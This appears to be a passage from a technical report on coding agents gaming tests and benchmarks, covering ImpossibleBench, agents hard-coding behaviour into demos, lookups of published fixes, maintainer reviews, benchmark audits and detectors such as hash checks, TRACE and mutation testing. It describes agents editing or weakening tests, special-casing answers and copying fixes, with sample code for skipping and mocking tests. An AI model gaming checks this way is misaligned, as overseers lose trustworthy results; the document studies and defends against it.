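Giving the agents a way to decline had a much larger effect. Zhong and colleagues told them that if they found an error in the task, they should submit a phrase asking for human help, and submitting it ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. The two OpenAI models, then, did most of their cheating only when they had no accepted way to stop. A pipeline that keeps returning work until the tests pass puts agents in the same situation whenever a test is wrong.

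Restricting access to the tests reduced cheating, though how much depended on how each model cheated. Making the tests read-only worked well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but didn't stop special-casing or altered comparisons. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all cheating but lowered scores on the original tasks. More elaborate tools tended to increase cheating.

On SWE-bench, agents cheated more often on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which goes against the idea that they cheat because the work is too hard. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand the code before it can cheat, which takes longer on a hard task.

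Anthropic has since tested newer models on impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the company's findings, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when a prompt warned against it. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition. With that many attempts, neither difference between the models would be statistically significant, and the one without the warning would amount to only three attempts. These rates shouldn't be ranked against those in ImpossibleBench, because changing the prompt alone moved GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. They do indicate that the behaviour persisted into 2026.

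### Full marks with the library switched off

The tests in ImpossibleBench are deliberately wrong. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents got full marks without delivering what they had been asked for, even though every test was correct.

Ma and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a web table component that lets users sort rows, select them and resize columns. The original is part of Microsoft's Fluent UI collection and uses the React framework. The agents had to reproduce its behaviour in a reusable library for another framework, Angular, and the instructions ruled out a mere demonstration app. The running React code served as the specification, so the agents had no vague description to misread. The study used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

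They scored each result with 222 browser tests. In six of the 18 runs, the agents did not know about the tests. In the other 12, they could run the suite as often as they liked and see the tests' names and results, but not their code. For half of those 12 runs, the prompt described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal". The rest had a looser prompt without that warning.

| | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs that bypassed the library | GPT: tests passed | GPT: runs that bypassed the library |
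|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the suite | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The browser tests need a page to click on, so agents had to build a demo to run them. The demo should call the library, but an agent can also write the behaviour directly into the demo. Ma and colleagues checked for this in selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation across the twelve runs with access to the suite, for a total of 48 checks. In 12 checks, the library contained working code that the demo never called, and in 8, the library had no working code for the feature. One GPT run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library.

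To confirm that the code their audit had classed as unused was in fact unused, Ma and colleagues performed a *no-op ablation*. They replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing and reran the tests for that feature. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests passed both before and after the change, so the demo must have been using its own copy of the code. The same change to a Claude run that also scored 222 left only 17 of the 29 passing. Replacing any of the 12 unused pieces of code caused no test failures, while replacing any of the three pieces classed as used, which served as controls, made some tests fail.

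Browser tests can't detect this fault because a page responds to a click the same way wherever its code is stored. More browser tests, even hidden from the agent, wouldn't have helped as long as they ran on the agent's own demo. A demo written by someone else would have exposed the fault, since it would have to call the library. Ma and colleagues built such demos for the runs where agents had no access to the suite, because those agents hadn't supplied any for the tests to use.

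That difference weakens the comparison between the groups. Without a demo, an agent had nowhere else to put the behaviour, so the zeros in the first row of the table were almost guaranteed. The runs with the suite also had a copy of the original React demo to imitate. Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes in these runs, against 17 to 27 minutes without the suite, so the higher scores may partly reflect more work. Ma and colleagues reply that component libraries normally come with a demo that uses them, and that a capable agent should know this. Regardless of the comparison, seven runs scored 221 or 222 while their demos bypassed at least part of the library.

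The sign rule raises an alarm here if the reference measure is the share of features for which the demo relied on the library. That share fell from 24 of 24 without access to the test suite to 28 of 48 with it, while the average share of tests passed rose from 76% to 98%. The count of 24 is slightly generous, because one Claude library had no arrow-key navigation of its own. If a team had instead used a second set of browser tests on the same demos as its reference measure, both figures would probably have risen.

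GPT bypassed the library in all five runs where it used the suite, whatever the prompt. In its remaining run, it had access to the suite but never ran the tests, and it delivered a real library that scored 161. Claude bypassed the library only under the looser prompt, though with three runs in each condition this could be chance. The looser prompt also changed several things at once, so the missing warning may not be the cause. Even Claude's four sound libraries lacked things that no test checked. Every Claude run without the suite included a package description for publishing the library and 10 or 11 files of its own tests. None of Claude's six runs with the suite included either.

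### Sealing off the published answers

SWE-bench Pro is made of bugs that developers of public projects have already fixed, so the answer to each task already exists. Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, measured how much agents benefit from this. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the company blocked agents' access to the project's stored history, which in some copies of the benchmark included the later fix, and to the internet, except for the registries from which programs install packages.

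| SWE-bench Pro | Standard set-up | Sealed set-up | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Cursor also used a model to review the records of 731 Opus runs, without giving it the pass or fail results. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

This figure and the 14-point drop measure different things. If 63% of successes relied on a published fix, those successes made up about 55% of all tasks. If Opus couldn't have solved any of them without the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, so Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of them by itself. Alternatively, the judge may have counted too many runs, or the sealed set-up may have left some answers within reach. Either way, the drop in score doesn't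 measure how often agents look up answers, because it leaves out every case in which they looked up an answer they didn't need.

The sealed set-up could also lower scores by blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so legitimate use seems to have contributed little to its score, but newer models might make more use of the internet in this way.

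The error can also run in the other direction, because a model can still use a fix it memorised in training, however well the experimenter seals the environment. Other routes to the fixes can remain open too. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report that a model at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, jumped 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of training. They became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such gain, and they found that the agent was reading fixes in the stored history. After they removed the history, agents searched for the fixes, not always successfully, on code-hosting sites, in web archives and in package registries. Package registries were the one source that Cursor left open.

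Adams and colleagues also found it hard to decide what counts as cheating. On a graphics task, an agent found a published program that had inspired the task but wasn't a copy of the answer. They regard relating a problem to similar solved ones as a key engineering skill, and wouldn't dismiss it as cheating. Adding an instruction not to use solutions specific to the task measurably reduced the behaviour in a model especially prone to it, but didn't end it.

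Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that a public benchmark is unreliable, because it was testing its own product against competitors' and prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says the company doesn't treat Composer's standard score as reliable. If each run covered a different task, the standard error of each drop would be about two points, so chance can't explain drops of this size. Jain warns that the exact size of the drops depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to find the answer.

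### Whether more capable models game more

Rogero (2026) calls the evidence on this question mixed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cursor found larger drops in newer models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found more cheating in more capable models, except for Claude. SpecBench found smaller gaps in more capable models.

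Cursor and SpecBench measure different gaps, which explains most of the conflict between them. SpecBench subtracts the held-out score from the visible score, which was nearly perfect for most agents. A model that builds better programs therefore narrows the gap, even if it is just as likely to game the tests. Cursor subtracts the score without published answers from the score with them, so a model that is better at finding answers can widen the gap. The same model could easily have a small gap in SpecBench and a large one in Cursor's experiment.

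Cursor's gap also depends on how many tasks are left for a published answer to rescue. Let s be the score in the sealed set-up, and r the share of the remaining tasks that the agent solves once the answers are within reach. Assuming that access never turns a success into a failure,

gap = (1 − s) × r.

Dividing the gap by 1 − s therefore gives r. These are Cursor's results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with the models working at their highest listed effort setting:

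| | Standard score | Sealed score (s) | Gap | Remaining tasks rescued (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points | 13% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points | 27% |

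Opus 4.8 left fewer tasks unsolved than Opus 4.6, which alone would have narrowed the gap, but the gap grew because r rose from 1% to 51%. On SWE-bench Pro, the same calculation gives an r of 52% for Opus 4.8 and 45% for Composer 2.5. Composer rescued a smaller share of the tasks it couldn't solve alone than Opus did, so its larger drop there reflects a larger number of such tasks.

Capability doesn't explain the whole pattern. Composer has the lowest sealed score in the table and the second-largest gap, while the GPT models have higher sealed scores and smaller gaps. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Training presumably accounts for some of these differences, but neither study investigated this.

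The results for the three Opus models also show a weakness of the sign rule. Between versions 4.6 and 4.8, the standard score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0. Because both scores rose, the rule would not have raised an alarm, even though about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared when the published answers were removed.

A model can show a small gap and still try to game its gate often. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in both of Cursor's comparisons, but Rogero reports that METR saw it attempt gaming in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Cursor's comparison counts only the attempts that changed a result, while METR's figure also includes those that gained the model nothing.

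## People reviewing code that passed, and auditing the tests

ImpossibleBench and Cursor's experiments still used a test suite to determine whether an agent had succeeded. People can also judge qualities that no test covers, such as whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project, and they can read the tests to find faulty ones. Both kinds of review are slow, so the samples are small.

### From METR's staff to the projects' maintainers

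METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent never saw the developers' tests, which METR ran on the finished code. It passed them on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and judged none fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

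A result of zero from only four passing runs is compatible with a true merge rate of just over 50%, and METR's staff didn't maintain either project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR therefore recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two came from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five models had written the patches without seeing the benchmark's tests. 265 of the patches had passed those tests and, as a check, METR also included 31 that had failed.

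The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but didn't say where any particular patch came from. It acknowledges that they could sometimes have guessed, because machine-written code has recognisable patterns and their own projects had already merged the human patches. The maintainers also saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that the order affected their decisions.

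The maintainers also had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project normally runs on every change, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. In the 2025 trial, missing tests alone would have ruled out all four passing runs. The tasks were also smaller than in that trial, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines compared with more than 500, so the two merge rates aren't comparable.

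### Correcting for strict reviewers

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The tests' pass rate needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed.

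METR reports an average gap of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together, the two figures imply that 57.6% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged 22.7%. The adjustment then works like this:

adjusted merge rate = 22.7% / 0.68 = 33.4%

adjusted gap = 57.6% − 33.4% = 24.2 points

The maintainers accepted about 39% of passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment. Accounts of the study differ because they use different rates. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted rates. METR's own headline of "roughly half" refers to the adjusted rates.

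Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. It is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. If maintainers accepted one in ten bad patches, the share of good code among passing patches would be about 50% instead of 58%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. Across that interval, the adjusted gap would range from 16 to 30 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted 39% or less of the human patches, which the data rule out.

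Finally, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. Even at that rate, the gap would be about 12 points.

### Why maintainers rejected passing code

The maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to fix the problem. The main reason changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

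METR also converted both sets of results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Patches that passed, from 95 tasks | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
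| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

If a team had used these models in sequence and measured quality by the maintainers' horizon, the sign rule would have raised an alarm at two of the four changes of model. The pass rate rose and the horizon fell from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, and again from Opus 4 to GPT-5. But METR warns that these horizons are unstable, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and the calculation has to extrapolate. If the team had instead summarised the same reviews by the share of patches accepted, the rule would not have raised an alarm at the change from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, because that share rose slightly.

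Nothing in these results shows an intent to game the tests. The agents couldn't see the tests, so they couldn't fit their code to them, except from memory. The benchmark's tests are meant to check that a patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else, so a patch that does both in an ugly style has done what the gate requires. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that many of the quality rejections came down to the maintainers' personal opinions. The patches that passed without fixing the problem are false passes in a stricter sense, but they could be plain mistakes that the tests missed.

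METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems with style and project conventions.

### A firm gap and an uncertain trend

The adjusted gap of 24.2 points has a standard error of 2.7 and appears in all three projects. METR also asked whether the gap was growing as newer models came out, and the answer depends on which data one includes. Standard errors are in brackets.

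| | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The growth estimated from all five models isn't significant at the 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that didn't lead when released, cuts the estimate by more than half, and the estimate for scikit-learn is negative. METR treats the trend as weak evidence. The standard errors don't account for the choice of models, and five models from two companies are a weak basis for any trend. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between their gaps may be due to the reviewers as much as the code.

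Even if the trend is real, the sign rule would not detect it, because the pass rate and the adjusted merge rate both rose while the gap between them widened. METR's trends with and without the adjustment together imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18.

The gap could widen this much without passing patches getting worse, because accepting more patches of the same quality also widens it. If 58% of passing patches had been good throughout, a pass rate rising by 28 points a year would have added about 12 points of false passes a year, slightly more than METR's estimate of 9.6.

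### Whether merge rates rose at all

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and concludes from the same five merge rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The essay tests how well three descriptions fit the data, namely an upward-sloping straight line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. It leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the other four and predicts the missing rate. The constant had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

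The data are too thin for that. The square roots of the scores give typical prediction errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the best and worst descriptions differ by only 1.4. Each merge rate has a standard error of four to six percentage points because it comes from only 95 tasks. With so few data points, leaving one out also penalises any description with more than one number to fit, especially a line, which has to extrapolate when the missing point is an endpoint. The constant also predicted better than the step, so anyone who accepts the test should also reject the late-2024 improvement that the essay describes from the graph.

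Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected to its choice of models. The series runs from Sonnet to Opus to GPT-5 and back to Sonnet, which mixes companies and product tiers. It also stops before Claude Opus 4.5, a model with which many users noticed an improvement. One reader added that maintainers might accept fewer than half of human contributions on the first pass too. According to the essay's postscript, it has no merge rates for models after Sonnet 4.5, but people also claimed rapid progress throughout 2025.

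METR co-author Joel Becker expects the opposite. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would soon disappear. The study's estimates of how fast the two time horizons grow are far too noisy to compare, so it can't settle this either. Becker's argument is also about when models will do as well by the maintainers' standard as they now do on the tests. By then, test scores will probably have risen too, so a gap could remain.

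### Tests that reject correct code

METR took the benchmark's tests as given, apart from its small check, but OpenAI examined them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported.

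They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82. In 49 of these, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the description left open. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 7 had other faults. The first kind of flaw could affect the `minutes` function like this:

```python
from durations import minutes, split_parts   # nobody asked for split_parts
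assert minutes("2h 15m") == 135
```

A correct `minutes` function fails unless its author also wrote a helper called `split_parts`. In a real case from the Pylint project, the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the description never mentions. The second kind occurs in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The developers' change fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

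The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where one would expect to find tests that reject correct code. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed.

If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score reported at the time, 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1 or 4.2. Passing an impossible task in ImpossibleBench meant breaking an instruction, but here the model only had to remember such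 details. In both cases, we can tell little from a pass about whether the model could have solved the task from its description.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the audit of SWE-bench Pro in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Codex agents then investigated each flagged task repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and their review classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

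Some tests were too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter worked partly from records of failed attempts, and a lenient test produces few of those. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a different kind of fault, in a task whose description asked for one space while the hidden test expected two.

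Not counting thin tests, each review found about a quarter of the tasks broken, mostly in ways that make a correct solution fail. Yet the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so agents must have been passing some of the broken tasks. They may have guessed what the tests checked for or, as Cursor's review of Opus 4.8 suggests, found the published fix.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check the Pylint and SymPy cases.

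### How a repair moves the pass rate

When a team repairs its tests, the pass rate changes even if the code doesn't. Of the 100 submissions in the first section, 20 were false passes and 5 were good submissions that the gate rejected. Suppose the team first repairs the tests that reject good code and then those that let bad code through.

| | Pass rate | Share of good code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
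| Original tests | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Overly strict tests repaired | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Lenient tests repaired too | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

The first repair raises the pass rate and widens the gap, which looks like gaming to anyone who doesn't know about the repair. If the reference measure happened to fall by a point that month, the sign rule would raise an alarm. The second repair cuts the pass rate by 20 points, which makes the agent look worse. To avoid both mistakes, a team can rerun the previous period's code against the repaired tests and compare the two periods on the same gate.

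OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to create the new benchmark, and that OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. The same GPT-4o model, running in the same agent program, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the 500 tasks of the new one.

Some of that increase could have come from discarding difficult tasks along with broken ones, so OpenAI compared scores among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks. But the screening also removed tasks that GPT-4o could solve. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, its score of 33.2% on the remaining 31.7% of tasks would mean an original score of about 10.5%. Its original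 score was 16%, so it had solved roughly 8% of the discarded tasks. It may have followed hints in the code, remembered the fix, or solved tasks that were never broken.

### Disagreement, changing standards and cost

Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI removed it if any one of them raised a serious objection, expecting to lose some sound tasks. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound task, and their errors were independent, the procedure would discard about 27% of sound tasks. That loss is acceptable when the goal is a clean benchmark, but the share of tasks removed would be a poor estimate of how many are broken. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the kinds of fault identified by the engineers and the agent pipeline overlapped in only 74% of cases, and their counts of broken tasks differed by 49.

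Maintainers showed similar disagreement about code when they rejected 32% of the 47 human patches, all of which their own projects had once accepted. Yet they rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have disagreed with the earlier decisions mostly about finishing touches. METR repeated its comparison using the four-fifths mark as the standard for acceptance and got similar results, so the main finding doesn't depend on exactly how finished maintainers require a patch to be.

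Reviewers' standards can also change over time. METR notes that maintainers may judge code differently as agents write and review more of it. If a project became more tolerant of clumsy code, its merge rate would rise even if the patches were no better, and a paired comparison would wrongly count the rise as an improvement in quality. A team could guard against this by slipping the same set of old patches into each round of reviews, much as METR did with its human patches. A change in the acceptance rate for those patches would show that the reviewers' standards had changed.

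Doing all this takes a lot of expert time, and METR ended up with between 30 and 63 passing patches per model, enough to detect only a large change between two models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to write down maintainers' standards for reuse. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of 150 tasks with criteria from more than 20 maintainers, at 40 hours of work per task. That is 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A submission scores zero if it fails any criterion a maintainer would treat as mandatory, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition claims that its benchmark has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. Like hidden tests, written criteria stop being an independent reference measure once a pipeline uses them to select code.

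A reviewer who sees only the finished patch also can't tell how the agent produced it. In METR's 2025 trial, the agent found the developers' own solution on GitHub in several runs. A copied solution could easily pass the tests and a maintainer's review, since a maintainer had already approved the original. METR excluded those runs after checking the steps the agent had taken.

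## Signs of gaming in the code and in the record of the run

The record of a run often shows how the agent produced its code. It contains the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and changed, the scores it received and, for some models, its written reasoning. A pipeline can search all of this for signs of gaming. Every such sign also appears in honest work, and the more often it does, the weaker it is as evidence of gaming.

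### Changes to the tests, their settings or the scorer

The most direct sign is a change to whatever decides the result. A program can detect one by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, before and after the run. Checking only the test files isn't enough, because an agent can leave them alone and change the settings instead:

```toml
[tool.pytest.ini_options]
addopts = "--deselect tests/test_minutes.py::test_hours_only"
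```

This setting makes pytest leave out one test. Edits to tests can also be legitimate, since a new feature needs new tests and a wrong expected answer needs correcting. The sign is therefore strongest when the agent's instructions forbid such edits.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this kind of check on agents that edit machine learning code. The script that scored the trained model was in the agent's folder. Atinafu and Cohen compared the script's hash before and after each run, logged which files the training code read, and compared the reported score with one from an untouched copy of the script. They classed a run as tampering or as a leak of test data only if the hash or the file log supported it. If only the scores differed, they called the run inconclusive.

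The agents tried to alter the scoring in half of the runs, and none of them read the test data during training. Scoring with the untouched copy of the scorer defeated every attempt, but median run time rose by 25% to 31%. The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents, because the two language models were small and old. The rate was also exactly 50% for both models, with equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, which would happen if one design edited the scorer every time and the other never did.

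The checks raised no false alarms in 960 control runs. But the control agent made no changes, so these runs don't test whether the checks would wrongly flag an agent that edits the scorer for a good reason. The two scores still differed in 11 of the runs, which supports the decision not to treat a difference alone as tampering. Atinafu and Cohen warn that their log can miss files read by a separate program that the agent starts.

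### Copied answers and weakened checks

A pipeline can search submitted code for the inputs and expected answers of the visible tests. This would catch the lookup table for `minutes`, but some honest code also contains test values. Gabor and colleagues show a program from EvilGenie that calculated the right answer, then compared it with a list of known answers. It used the list only to print the number of decimals the checker required. They didn't count this as reward hacking, though one of their model judges did. The search can also miss real cases. In SpecBench, a "compiler" that stored GCC's outputs identified each test program by its hash, so a search for the text of those programs would have found nothing.

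An agent that may edit tests can also weaken them without deleting any:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
def test_hours_only():
    assert minutes("3h") == 180

def test_both_parts():
    with patch("durations.minutes", return_value=135) as minutes:
        assert minutes("2h 15m") == 135

def test_minutes_only():
    assert minutes("45m") is not None
```

The first test never runs. The second replaces the function with a mock, a stand-in that always returns 135, and so tests only the mock. The third accepts any answer. Developers also use each of these techniques legitimately, for example skipping a test that needs another operating system or using a mock to avoid charging a real credit card. A search can count skips and mocks, but someone has to read the test to see whether it still checks anything.

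### Sudden jumps and fixes without a search

A sudden jump in the score can be a sign of gaming. In SpecBench, the visible score rose from 53% to 97% when the agent replaced its compiler with a table of stored outputs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites an agent that appeared to make graphics-processor code 100 times faster but had bypassed the correctness check. However, a score can also jump because the agent fixed one faulty import that had made every test fail, and an agent that games the tests by adding a special case for each failure raises its score gradually. The evidence is a set of individual cases, which give no false-alarm rate, so a jump is mainly a reason to read the change that caused it.

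A correct patch after almost no exploration is also suspicious, because an agent that opens one file and submits the developers' exact fix may have found it in the project's history or remembered it from training. Such a patch can also be legitimate, since some bugs are easy and an error message may name the faulty line.

The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor measure of how much it explored. A model can take an answer from a hint and still write a long derivation that appears to lead to it. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained one model to exploit a planted shortcut and another without the shortcut, the length of the two models' reasoning changed in similar ways.

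### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues instead measured how much of its reasoning a model needs. Their method is called TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It takes a finished piece of reasoning, cuts it off at a certain point, makes the model answer immediately, and records the reward. Repeating this at several points gives a curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. Here are two invented examples:

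| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when the model works out the answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reward when the model uses a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models end with full reward, but the area under the first curve is 0.26 and under the second 0.94. This area is the TRACE score, and a high score means that the model could have passed early. The method classifies a response as gaming if its score exceeds the same model's average before training.

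Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this on small models they had trained with planted shortcuts. In one coding experiment, the prompt contained the solution. In another, any program with the word `else` earned full reward. To identify the responses that depended on a shortcut, they replaced the hint with a wrong one or scored the response without the loophole.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of gamed responses that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on leaked code solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a larger model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1. On mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1 and the larger model about 0.7.

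TRACE detects shortcuts that are easier than the task, so it might miss a laborious trick such as building a table of 2,900 lines. It might also flag an honest answer to an easy question, because that answer comes early too. The method works by cutting a model's reasoning short, so it needs some reasoning to cut, and the smallest model learned to skip its reasoning when `else` was enough. Using TRACE as a penalty in training could backfire. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that models would learn to hold back the shortcut until the end of their reasoning.

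Reading the model's reasoning worked better when the shortcut itself required reasoning. If the hint was a calculation instead of a plain answer, the model had to write out the steps, and the judge could see them. This evidence may be getting weaker, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing can also find weakened tests. A program makes small faults in working code, creating faulty versions called *mutants*, and reruns the tests on each one. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines a test as killing a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the test suite kills.

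Take a correct version of the `minutes` function:

```python
def minutes(text):
    h = re.search(r"(\d+)h", text)
    m = re.search(r"(\d+)m", text)
    return (int(h[1]) * 60 if h else 0) + (int(m[1]) if m else 0)
```

The three visible tests check "2h 15m", "1h 05m" and "0h 40m". Here is how they do against six mutants:

| Fault | Killed by the visible tests |
|---|---|
| Multiplies hours by 61 | Yes |
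| Subtracts minutes instead of adding them | Yes |
| Reads only one digit of the minutes | Yes |
| Reads only one digit of the hours | No |
| Counts missing hours as 1 | No |
| Counts missing minutes as 1 | No |

The mutation score is 50%. Adding the held-out tests "12h 30m", "45m" and "3h" would raise it to 100%, because each kills one of the three surviving mutants. If an agent instead replaced every expected answer in the three visible tests with `is not None`, those tests would still pass, but the mutation score would drop to zero.

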